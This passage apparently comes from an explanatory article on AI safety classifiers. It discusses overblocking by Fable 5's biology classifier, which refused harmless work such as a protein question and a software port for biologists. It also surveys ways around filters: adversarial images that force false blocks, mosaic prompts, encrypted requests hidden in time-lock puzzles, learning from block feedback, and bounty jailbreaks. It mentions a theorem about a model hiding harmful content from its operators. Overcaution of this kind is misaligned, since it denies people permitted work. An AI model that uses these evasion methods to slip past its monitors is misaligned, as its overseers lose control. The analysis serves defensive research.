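About one block in 526 would be correct. Perfect detection would only raise the number of correct blocks from 9.5 to ten. The share of blocks that are correct depends much more on how common harmful requests are. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, 19% of the blocks would be correct.

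The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold in the same imaginary service, assuming the classifier catches 80% of harmful exchanges at the loosest setting, 95% at the middle one and 99% at the strictest.

| Flag rate | Blocks a day | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 124 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 525 |
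| 0.5% | 50,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 5,050 |

The last column averages over all the catches, so it understates how many blocks a stricter threshold adds for each additional catch. Going from the middle setting to the strictest adds 45,000 blocks and catches only 0.4 more harmful exchanges a day, which is about 112,500 blocks for each additional catch.

Even the strictest setting can be worthwhile if the harm is catastrophic. If a wrong block costs a user the equivalent of one dollar in lost time, that setting is justified when a missed harmful exchange does more than about $112,500 of damage on average. If one missed exchange in 100,000 led to an attack that cost $100 billion, the average would be $1 million, and the strict threshold would be justified. The same threshold would be far too strict for a classifier that detects swearing.

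The weak point in this argument is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody can measure. A blocked attacker can also try again, so an additional catch may prevent less harm than the calculation assumes. I would be suspicious of a precise threshold derived this way, but the calculation does show why a threshold isn't necessarily wrong just because it produces thousands of false positives for each catch.

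Monitoring that runs after delivery can operate at a much higher false-positive rate than blocking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which can be wrong. Blocking at a 1% false-positive rate would cause about 100,000 wrong blocks a day in the imaginary service. The same rate is tolerable for monitoring because a false alarm interrupts nobody, and reviewers can use the priority score in each assessment to decide where to start.

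### Who bears the cost

An average flag rate is a poor guide to how often a particular user will be wrongly blocked. At 0.05%, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would see a wrong block about once every 40 days. But false positives cluster around certain subjects. If biologists sent 1% of the traffic and received all the false positives, the classifier would wrongly block about 5% of their messages.

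The problem grows with the length of the task. At the December test's rate of 0.05% of queries, an AI agent that works through 200 exchanges in one session has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the blocks are independent. A rate per query therefore can't be compared directly with a rate per session, such as the "less than 5% of sessions" that Anthropic gave for Fable 5.

A block partway through a task wastes the work already done. LatchBio tests models on the analysis of biological data. It found that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals by Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens.

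### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When the company launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the biology classifier to catch nearly all biology requests. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

The classifier flagged some innocent questions. A reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a fallback, though the same question worked soon afterwards. Patro (2026) describes a less trivial case in *Fable is not a useful model*. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity from RNA data, and wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The classifier flagged the detailed plan immediately. The task was software engineering,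 which Anthropic had advertised as one of the model's main strengths, but the software was for biologists.

Users had made similar complaints about an earlier model. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted over 30 reports in April 2026 of that model's classifier flagging seemingly harmless content, including work in structural biology. The count includes only people who complained, so it can't be turned into a rate.

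One of Anthropic's two main reasons for blocking so much was that the model had become good enough at biology to worry about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the unprotected model probably could not replace the world-class specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. They had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

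Anthropic also argues that dangerous biology is hard to distinguish from useful biology. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to exploit this difficulty by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

The other reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch of Fable 5 by weeks or months. Speed seems to explain why a question about protein got a fallback better than the danger does. It is also a fairly good defence of the decision, because biologists still had Opus 4.8, which is what they would have had during a delay, and everyone else got the new model sooner. Anthropic also gained from the early launch, and users like Patro lost time finding out what the model would not do.

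Anthropic released the retrained, narrower biology classifier on August 6. The classifier's rewritten constitution described harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic had asked internal and outside experts to comment on the changes. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually get through, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking had become a running joke by then, and quotes one observer's quip that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

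Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. Retraining can do better because it changes which texts get high scores. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes.

The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic wants to keep, so it doesn't show how much false positives fell. Anthropic also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no detection rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced safety.

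Many biologists gained little from the update. Fable 5 still triggers a fallback for requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Safeguards can also get stricter over time. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, although it says the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

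### What fallbacks do to benchmark scores

Independent testers had to decide whether to count a fallback model's answers as Fable 5's. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares the two ways of scoring on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Fable 5 got 93.18% and ranked second with fallback answers included, but got 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

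The gap of about 38 percentage points consists of questions that the classifier diverted and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Users with fallback enabled therefore lost very little on these questions, but without it they would have had no answer to more than a third of the test. The effect depends heavily on the subject. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

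Other testers found smaller but noticeable effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The problem continued with the next model, mainly in technical operations work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of 262 tasks on its SRE Bench needed help from a fallback model, and that counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.69%.

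Both ways of scoring are valid. A score that includes fallbacks reflects what a user of Anthropic's apps receives, while one that counts them as failures is closer to what a developer gets with fallback switched off. But Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so either score may become inaccurate after it is published. Retuning also makes it harder for researchers who use such a model in their work to reproduce results.

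### Refusal, fallback, appeal and verified access

A plain refusal is the simplest response to a flagged request, and Anthropic used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A blocked user saw an error message and could rephrase the request, send feedback or switch by hand to the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded data, such as the long identifiers programmers use to label versions of their code, could trigger the filters, which few users would guess from an error message.

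Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so a stricter threshold is easier to justify. In the earlier calculation, if fallback reduced the cost of a wrong block from one dollar to ten cents, the strictest setting would pay off once each missed exchange caused about $11,250 of damage, instead of $112,500.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how this works in the company's apps. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if it still contains the original request. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they turn on fallback.

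Some users also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does the same for two other categories, and says all of these categories have the fewest false positives. It does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier stops before any output.

Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't give a dangerous answer either. Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for biology fallbacks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch, reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on that judgement as well as on the classifier. A company whose second-best model is also dangerous would need to fall back to a weaker one or refuse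 the request.

Attackers can also learn from a visible fallback which requests the classifier caught. Hiding the fallback would prevent this, but it would also mislead honest users. After an outcry, Anthropic dropped a plan to secretly degrade some answers about AI development.

An appeal to a human reviewer would give a wrongly blocked user a second decision. Anthropic invites feedback on its help page and uses it to improve the classifier, but the page describes no way to have a person reconsider an individual block. Staffing seems manageable. If one in ten of the 5,000 blocks in the imaginary service led to an appeal, and each took five minutes to review, the work would keep five or six people busy. Judging the appeals would be harder, because a reviewer sees much the same text as the classifier, plus the user's explanation, and a capable attacker can prepare a good explanation. Appeals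 would probably work well for obvious mistakes, such as blocking the protein question, and badly for virology. They would also come too late for someone in the middle of a task.

Verified access avoids this by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the program as invite-only, which leaves out students and independent researchers who haven't been invited.

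Visible fallback looks like the best default for a classifier that guards against weapons, with verified access for professionals whose ordinary work the classifier blocks. An appeal process would also help, mainly by showing the company which harmless requests the classifier keeps blocking.

### Attacks that force false positives

A flag rate measured on ordinary traffic no longer holds if somebody deliberately causes false positives. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this with guard models, which are safety classifiers that screen requests for another model. They altered harmless pictures in ways people would not notice, then simulated users who included the pictures in ordinary requests. Four guard models wrongly rejected 78% to 84% of these requests, even though the attacker did not know what the users would write.

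The attacker in these tests had full access to the guard model, which is realistic for models that anyone can download. The result is weaker evidence about private classifiers like Anthropic's. But Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that a user didn't write can already trigger a block, and an attacker could in principle plant such text.

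Such an attack harms users who have done nothing wrong and can't see what is wrong with their request. If 10,000 requests a day to the imaginary service contained altered pictures, a success rate of 84% would add 8,400 wrong blocks to the usual 5,000. Fallback would soften the effect, and a notice identifying the offending file would let users remove it. Raising the threshold to stop the complaints would be a mistake, because the classifier would then let more harmful requests through.

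## Finding harmful content the classifier does not recognise

Moving the threshold does little about a blind spot, a kind of harmful content that the classifier systematically fails to recognise. Suppose the threshold blocks 0.1% of ordinary traffic, and harmful text in the blind spot has the same distribution of scores as ordinary traffic. The classifier then catches only 0.1% of that harmful text. Lowering the threshold until it blocks 1% of ordinary traffic produces ten times as many wrong blocks and still lets 99% of the harmful text through.

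A tester can often tell a blind spot from an ordinary miss by the classifier's scores. Ordinary misses tend to score just below the threshold, while texts in a blind spot score about as low as harmless ones. The right fix depends on the cause. The training data may lack the content, the classifier may see too little context, someone may have spread the harm over several requests, or an agent may do harm through actions that contain no harmful text.

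### Content missing from the training data

Language is the best-studied gap in training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight guard models judge whether an assistant's replies break a policy, using conversations in English and ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for six of the models. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

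| Guard model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Some of the decline may come from bad translations. The team used Google Translate, and native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. Still, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lost almost 30 points when the policy was translated as well as the conversation, so anyone using it should probably keep the policy in English.

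A classifier may be weaker in English than in a rare language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, 22 of which were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. The study measured the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers, but it is still a good reason to test classifiers in every language. A tester can ask native speakers to translate matched harmful and harmless texts, then compare the share of harmful texts the classifier catches in each language at the same false-positive rate.

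Adding the missing language to the training data seems to be an effective fix. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on English and ten Indian languages. On users' prompts, the model reached an F1 of 0.891 in English and an average of 0.879 in the Indian languages.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *TRACE* (2026) shows that this reasoning can contain prohibited details even when the final answer is a refusal. Most benchmarks for guard models would not reveal this problem because they cover only prompts and final answers. A product that shows users the reasoning needs a classifier that checks it, and a test set that includes harmful reasoning followed by harmless answers.

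A tester can also present the same content in several formats and compare the scores. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend using detection based on meaning and converting text to a standard form before classifying it.

New hazards are harder to notice because they are missing from both the old constitution and any test set built from it. Subject experts have to compare the constitution with what has recently become possible in their field. The lasting fix is to add a category to the constitution and retrain the classifier. Until that is done, a model that reads the written policy can check for the new hazard.

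### Harm that depends on context

Some answers are harmful only in light of the question, so exchange classifiers read both. To check whether a classifier uses the question, a tester can pair one answer with two questions, only one of which makes the answer harmful. If the score barely changes, the training data probably need more such pairs.

Reading the prompt and the response together probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than the halved failure rate suggests. Red-teamers working for Cunningham and colleagues found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, red-teamers would still find two or fewer vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

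Some of the relevant context lies outside the conversation. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A classifier can account for this only if its input lists the model's tools and permissions.

### Harm spread over several requests

Several harmless-looking requests can produce answers that can be combined into something prohibited. Malicious software, for instance, can consist of functions that are all common in legitimate programs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship* (2023).

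A classifier that reads a whole conversation may detect a prohibited project split across several requests, but it is much less likely to if the requests come in separate conversations. To test for this, a subject expert can divide a prohibited project into parts, and the tester can score each part alone and then all of them together. If only the combined text crosses the threshold, the classifier can recognise the project but needs more of the text at once. The fix is to link conversations from the same account, as OpenAI's monitoring across conversations does, though this won't catch someone who uses several unconnected accounts. If the combined text also scores low, the training data need to include complete projects of this kind.

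### Agents whose actions contain no harmful text

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. The same command, such as deleting a folder or forwarding a file, may be exactly what the user wanted or a serious breach. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains that an agent's safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across the whole interaction. *Unsafer in Many Turns* found that agents became substantially less safe when single harmful requests were spread over several turns.

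Guard models trained on chat don't transfer well to monitoring agents. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested guard models on records of multi-step tool use. *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a summary of that work, reports that the guards' performance had a correlation of 0.79 with skill at reasoning about structured data, but close to zero with scores on standard jailbreak benchmarks. A good jailbreak score is therefore little reason to trust a guard model to monitor an agent.

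A tester can check whether the classifier misses unauthorised actions by replaying each recorded task in two versions, with the same action authorised in one and unauthorised in the other. The classifier needs the user's request, the tool descriptions and the earlier steps to tell the versions apart.

The timing of the check is a separate choice. A guard that reviews the full record after the agent finishes has the most information, but it acts too late to prevent any harm. *ToolSafe* (2026) argues for checking each tool call before it runs. In its tests, giving the guard's feedback to the agent cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average.

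A guard model that is good at judging complete records isn't necessarily good at judging single steps, or vice versa. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that the guard model AgentDoG was better than its base model at judging complete records but worse at judging single steps. StepGuard's own model was about equally accurate at both, scoring 83.0% on complete records and 84.8% on single steps.

The guard's test result is good compared with other guards but falls far short of what a sole gatekeeper needs. Even if it wrongly blocked just 1.5% of ordinary steps, about a tenth of its overall error rate in the test, a 200-step task would have a 95% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors were independent.

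### Why synthetic tests flatter a classifier

A classifier usually does well on test examples generated by the same model as its training data, even if the team keeps the two sets separate. If that model never produces a particular way of asking for dangerous help, both sets lack it. The classifier can also learn patterns in that model's writing, such as how it phrases a dangerous question, and those patterns are in the test set too.

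In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured a similar effect by training linear probes on 18 public collections of harmful and harmless prompts, 105,000 prompts in all. In the usual test, which holds back some prompts from every collection, one probe reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Fomin then held back one whole collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one held back. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

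The probes had partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Some collections contained only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones, so even the layout of an email could be enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection correctly 96.6% of the time. Accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average across five collections that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so single-label collections explain only part of the problem. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

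Newly written prompts can produce an even larger drop. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts mostly put harmful requests in a professional setting and avoided openly harmful wording.

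Part of the drop for some other models comes from the mix of prompts. The public set included 500 harmless prompts, which most of the guards got right, while the new set had only ten. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's accuracy, calculated from the published rates, still falls from about 90% to roughly a third. The larger Llama Guard 3 model falls by at most three points, compared with 26 across all prompts. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set.

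Young suspects that some guard models were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that this isn't proven. The new prompts were few, all in English, and written for the study to be hard. They show that Qwen3Guard has a large blind spot, but not how often real users would run into it.

Two of the guard models sometimes wrote the harmful content themselves instead of giving a verdict, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. A builder who uses a text-writing model as a classifier should have the surrounding program block anything that isn't a clear verdict.

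### Building an independent test set

An independent test set should be based on what would cause harm rather than on the constitution. Subject experts who haven't read the constitution can write down what would help someone do damage, along with innocent requests that resemble it. Comparing their judgements with the constitution reveals gaps in the policy, and comparing them with the classifier's decisions reveals gaps in what the classifier learned. A test set generated from the constitution can reveal only the second kind of gap.

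The texts should come from several unrelated sources, such as experts, red-teamers and real traffic that investigators have confirmed as harmful. Each source needs both harmful and harmless texts on the same subjects, so that a text's source doesn't reveal its label. At least two people should label each text without seeing the classifier's score. The team should keep the set private so that its texts don't end up in anyone's training data.

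Abdullahi and colleagues based their benchmark on questions from 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. But GPT-5 then wrote the policies, and two other models wrote the conversations. The use of model-written text may help explain why all seven general-purpose models in the study scored at least 94 in English. The team warns that this text may contain artefacts of the models that wrote it.

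Evaluators should break results down by source and focus mostly on the worst one, since a good average can hide a source on which the classifier fails completely. Small samples prove little, since a classifier that misses none of 60 harmful texts in a language could still have a true miss rate of 5% in that language.

Builders who use a linear probe can look for the shortcuts directly. Fomin calculates a retention score for each feature that the probe uses:

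r(j) = the smallest value, over all sources i, of w(j, without i) / w(j)

Here w(j) is the feature's weight after training on all the data, and w(j, without i) is its weight after training without source i. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data but 0.3 without one source, its retention is 0.15, and it probably identifies that source more than harm. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features in Fomin's probes were shortcuts.

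### Six filters against published attacks

The most useful comparison of filters on a common set of attacks is *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers paired each of 417 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied published jailbreak methods to the harmful prompts, sent the resulting prompts to seven language models, and ran six filters on the models' inputs and outputs.

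The table shows results averaged over the eight attack types tried on GPT-4 Turbo. The last column comes from a separate test on the harmless prompts.

| Filter | Inputs flagged | Outputs flagged | Passed both checks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 57% | 33% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | over 99% | 22% | under 1% | 100% |
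| InjecGuard | 69% | 54% | 22% | 6% |
| GradSafe (inputs only) | 40% | – | about 60% | 12% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 97% | about 75% | 1% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are currently winning, because at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. That is true but not very reassuring, since PromptGuard achieved its near-perfect detection by flagging every harmless prompt as well. Among the usable filters, o3 did best, but it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

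The averages can also hide attack types that a classifier almost entirely misses. OpenAI's moderation API flagged every input from one attack type but only 1% of the inputs from another. It flagged 53% of the outputs from the second type, which is a good reason to check outputs as well as inputs. Llama Guard and o3 both flagged 96% of the inputs from the multi-turn attack, presumably because the harmful purpose was clear by the end of the conversation.

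The output figures cover every attempted attack, including those that GPT-4 Turbo refused, and a filter has no reason to flag a refusal. So an attempt that passed both checks may not have produced a harmful answer.

Two features of the test make the filters look better than they would in use, and the first is the threshold for flagging a prompt. Every filter flagged at least 5% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were on sensitive topics, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, but a filter set to flag only 0.1% of ordinary traffic might well catch fewer attacks.

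The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can see what gets blocked and try something else. Researchers had designed most of them to defeat a model's refusals when no filter was present, so they had no reason to make the attacks look innocent to a filter. The one method designed to sound natural got past some of the filters more often. Because the attacks were public, the filters' developers could have trained on them.

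A test with fixed attacks is still worth running after every retraining, because it is easy to repeat and any failure reveals a problem with the filter. Passing the test shows only that those particular attacks no longer work.

### What the impossibility results assume

Better data can remove many blind spots, but theoretical work suggests that some would remain. Glukhov and colleagues first consider computer programs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, implies that no general procedure can always determine from a program's text whether its behaviour belongs to a forbidden class, so no filter can reliably recognise every malicious program a model might write. The team acknowledges that the theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, but detecting malicious software is hard on real computers too.

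Their next argument concerns filters that read only the output. Let g be any reversible transformation of text, such as encryption. If a text y is forbidden, then g(y) should also be forbidden for a user who can reverse g, because that user can recover y. But for any permitted text x, some g turns y into x. A filter that accounts for every possible g must therefore forbid x as well. It follows that such a filter must forbid either every text or none.

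This result assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation correctly and that the user might know how to reverse it. It also doesn't cover filters that read the input along with the output, such as exchange classifiers.

Mosaic prompts are a problem for any filter that judges one conversation at a time. Glukhov and colleagues write the forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that combines them. The catch is that the user has to know S. At the extreme, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but only someone who already has the text knows how to arrange them. For weapons, knowing which pieces are needed and how they fit together is much of the expertise, so a mosaic would probably help an expert more than a novice. A user may be able to get part of S from the model, though.

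*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of limit, which depends on computing power. It shows that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is some model, and some way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

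r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, t times in a row, and cryptographers believe that extra processors don't speed this up. The maker can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives 16. The maker instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, keeps the remainder 4 and calculates 2^4 = 16. This shortcut saves much more work when t is very large.

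In the proof, a prompt that looks innocent contains an encrypted harmful request. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle that unlocks the request, but the filter does not.

Besides the existence of such puzzles, the theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, works without access to the model's internals, and lets innocent prompts through. The proof also uses a model that Ball and colleagues built to decode and obey hidden requests. They admit that this model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that deployed systems, with unmodified models, already have the weakness the theorem predicts.

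Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. But it assumes that the model hides harmful content in its own answers and that neither the model nor the filter can directly check for the harm. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a model working against its operators than to a person misusing an ordinary model.

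Reading only the prompt is not enough for a filter weaker than the model it guards. This gap in computing power exists in practice, since Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the models they protect. Reading the answer helps because the model has already done the decoding by then. A linear probe may also help. It reads the model's activations, so it is not an external filter in the theorem's sense, and the theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that it would catch encoded requests.

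Defenders can reply that an imperfect filter is enough if it makes attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. Glukhov and colleagues partly agree. They point out that computer security often deals with unsolvable problems, and recommend measures such as access controls and user monitoring. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which proves another impossibility result, also warns against concluding that defence is futile. Its theorems cover only defences that change smoothly with the input and preserve usefulness. They leave out discontinuous filters, which seem to include any classifier that simply blocks or allows.

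There is some evidence that defenders can make jailbreaks harder to find. Cunningham's red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got reasonably detailed answers to all the test questions from the model behind the older pair of classifiers, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. That much work would deter many people, but anyone who gets hold of a working jailbreak can reuse it until the company finds it and retrains the classifier.

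## Testing the classifier against attackers who adapt to it

In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to the defence, using whatever feedback the defence gives. Tests with fixed attacks can badly overstate how well a defence will hold up against adaptive ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the failure rates near zero.

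Anthropic found a similar gap in a classifier meant to stop users from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's tests, updates to the classifier cut the success rate of replayed attacks from 31.5% to 0.4%. An automated attacker that could adapt still succeeded, with only 3 to 3.5 times as many requests as before. In real traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so the classifier updates may not account for all of these declines.

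### What the attacker can see

Adaptive attackers differ mainly in how much feedback they get. An ordinary user learns only whether the classifier blocked a message, and a visible fallback reveals the same thing. An attacker who sees the classifier's score learns more, because the score shows whether a change helped even when both versions are blocked. An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate how the score depends on every part of the text and practise on a copy that nobody monitors. Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, but an attacker would have to steal the weights of Anthropic's classifiers or be an insider.

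Some commercial classifiers give their scores to any customer. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Jev, a safety judge from TypeSafe AI that answers preset questions with probabilities. Jev costs about four cents per million tokens, so an attacker can buy access and practise against it before approaching a product that uses it. TypeSafe also publishes a recommended list of questions, and if a product copies the list, an attacker doesn't have to guess its policy.

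Hiding the score helps the defender, but a yes-or-no answer is still information. One such answer carries at most one bit, and bits add up: 20 of them can in principle single out one possibility among 2^20, or about a million. An answer carries less than one bit if the attacker could have predicted it. The average is

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a block. If the classifier blocks 99.9% of an attacker's attempts, each answer is worth about 0.011 bits. A strong classifier therefore gives information away slowly, but 100,000 attempts would still yield about 1,100 bits. Much depends on how many attempts the company allows before it bans the account.

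Government testers get more access than these attackers are likely to have unless they obtain the model's weights. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave the American and British AI testing institutes early prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of its models, including some with no safeguards. With an unprotected version, testers can distinguish what the classifier stops from what the model would refuse anyway.

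### How a bounty measures robustness

Most of the published human testing of Anthropic's classifiers comes from bug bounties. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues report, participants tried to find a universal jailbreak for eight assigned questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, listing the details a harmful answer would contain, and further model calls graded participants' answers against it.

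An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the points of an answer from a model without safeguards. If the unguarded answer earned 12 points, for example, the jailbroken one needed six. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that reached this level on more than five of the eight questions. To compare systems that received different amounts of testing, the team calculated

vulnerability rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / attempts

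The cutoff excludes some serious failures. An attack that got complete answers to five questions would not count, although those answers might be enough for someone who already knew the rest. The comparison with an unguarded model is a strength of the protocol because it keeps vague answers from counting as successes.

The protocol comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used ten questions, invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did, so we can learn little from these results about a classifier that people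 would want to use.

A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

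### Four systems and their margins of error

The table gives the results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with a 95% confidence interval for each.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
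| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. For a count of one, the lower limit is the average a for which one or more events would occur just 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average b for which one or fewer would:

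1 − e^(−a) = 0.025, so a = 0.025

e^(−b) · (1 + b) = 0.025, so b = 5.57

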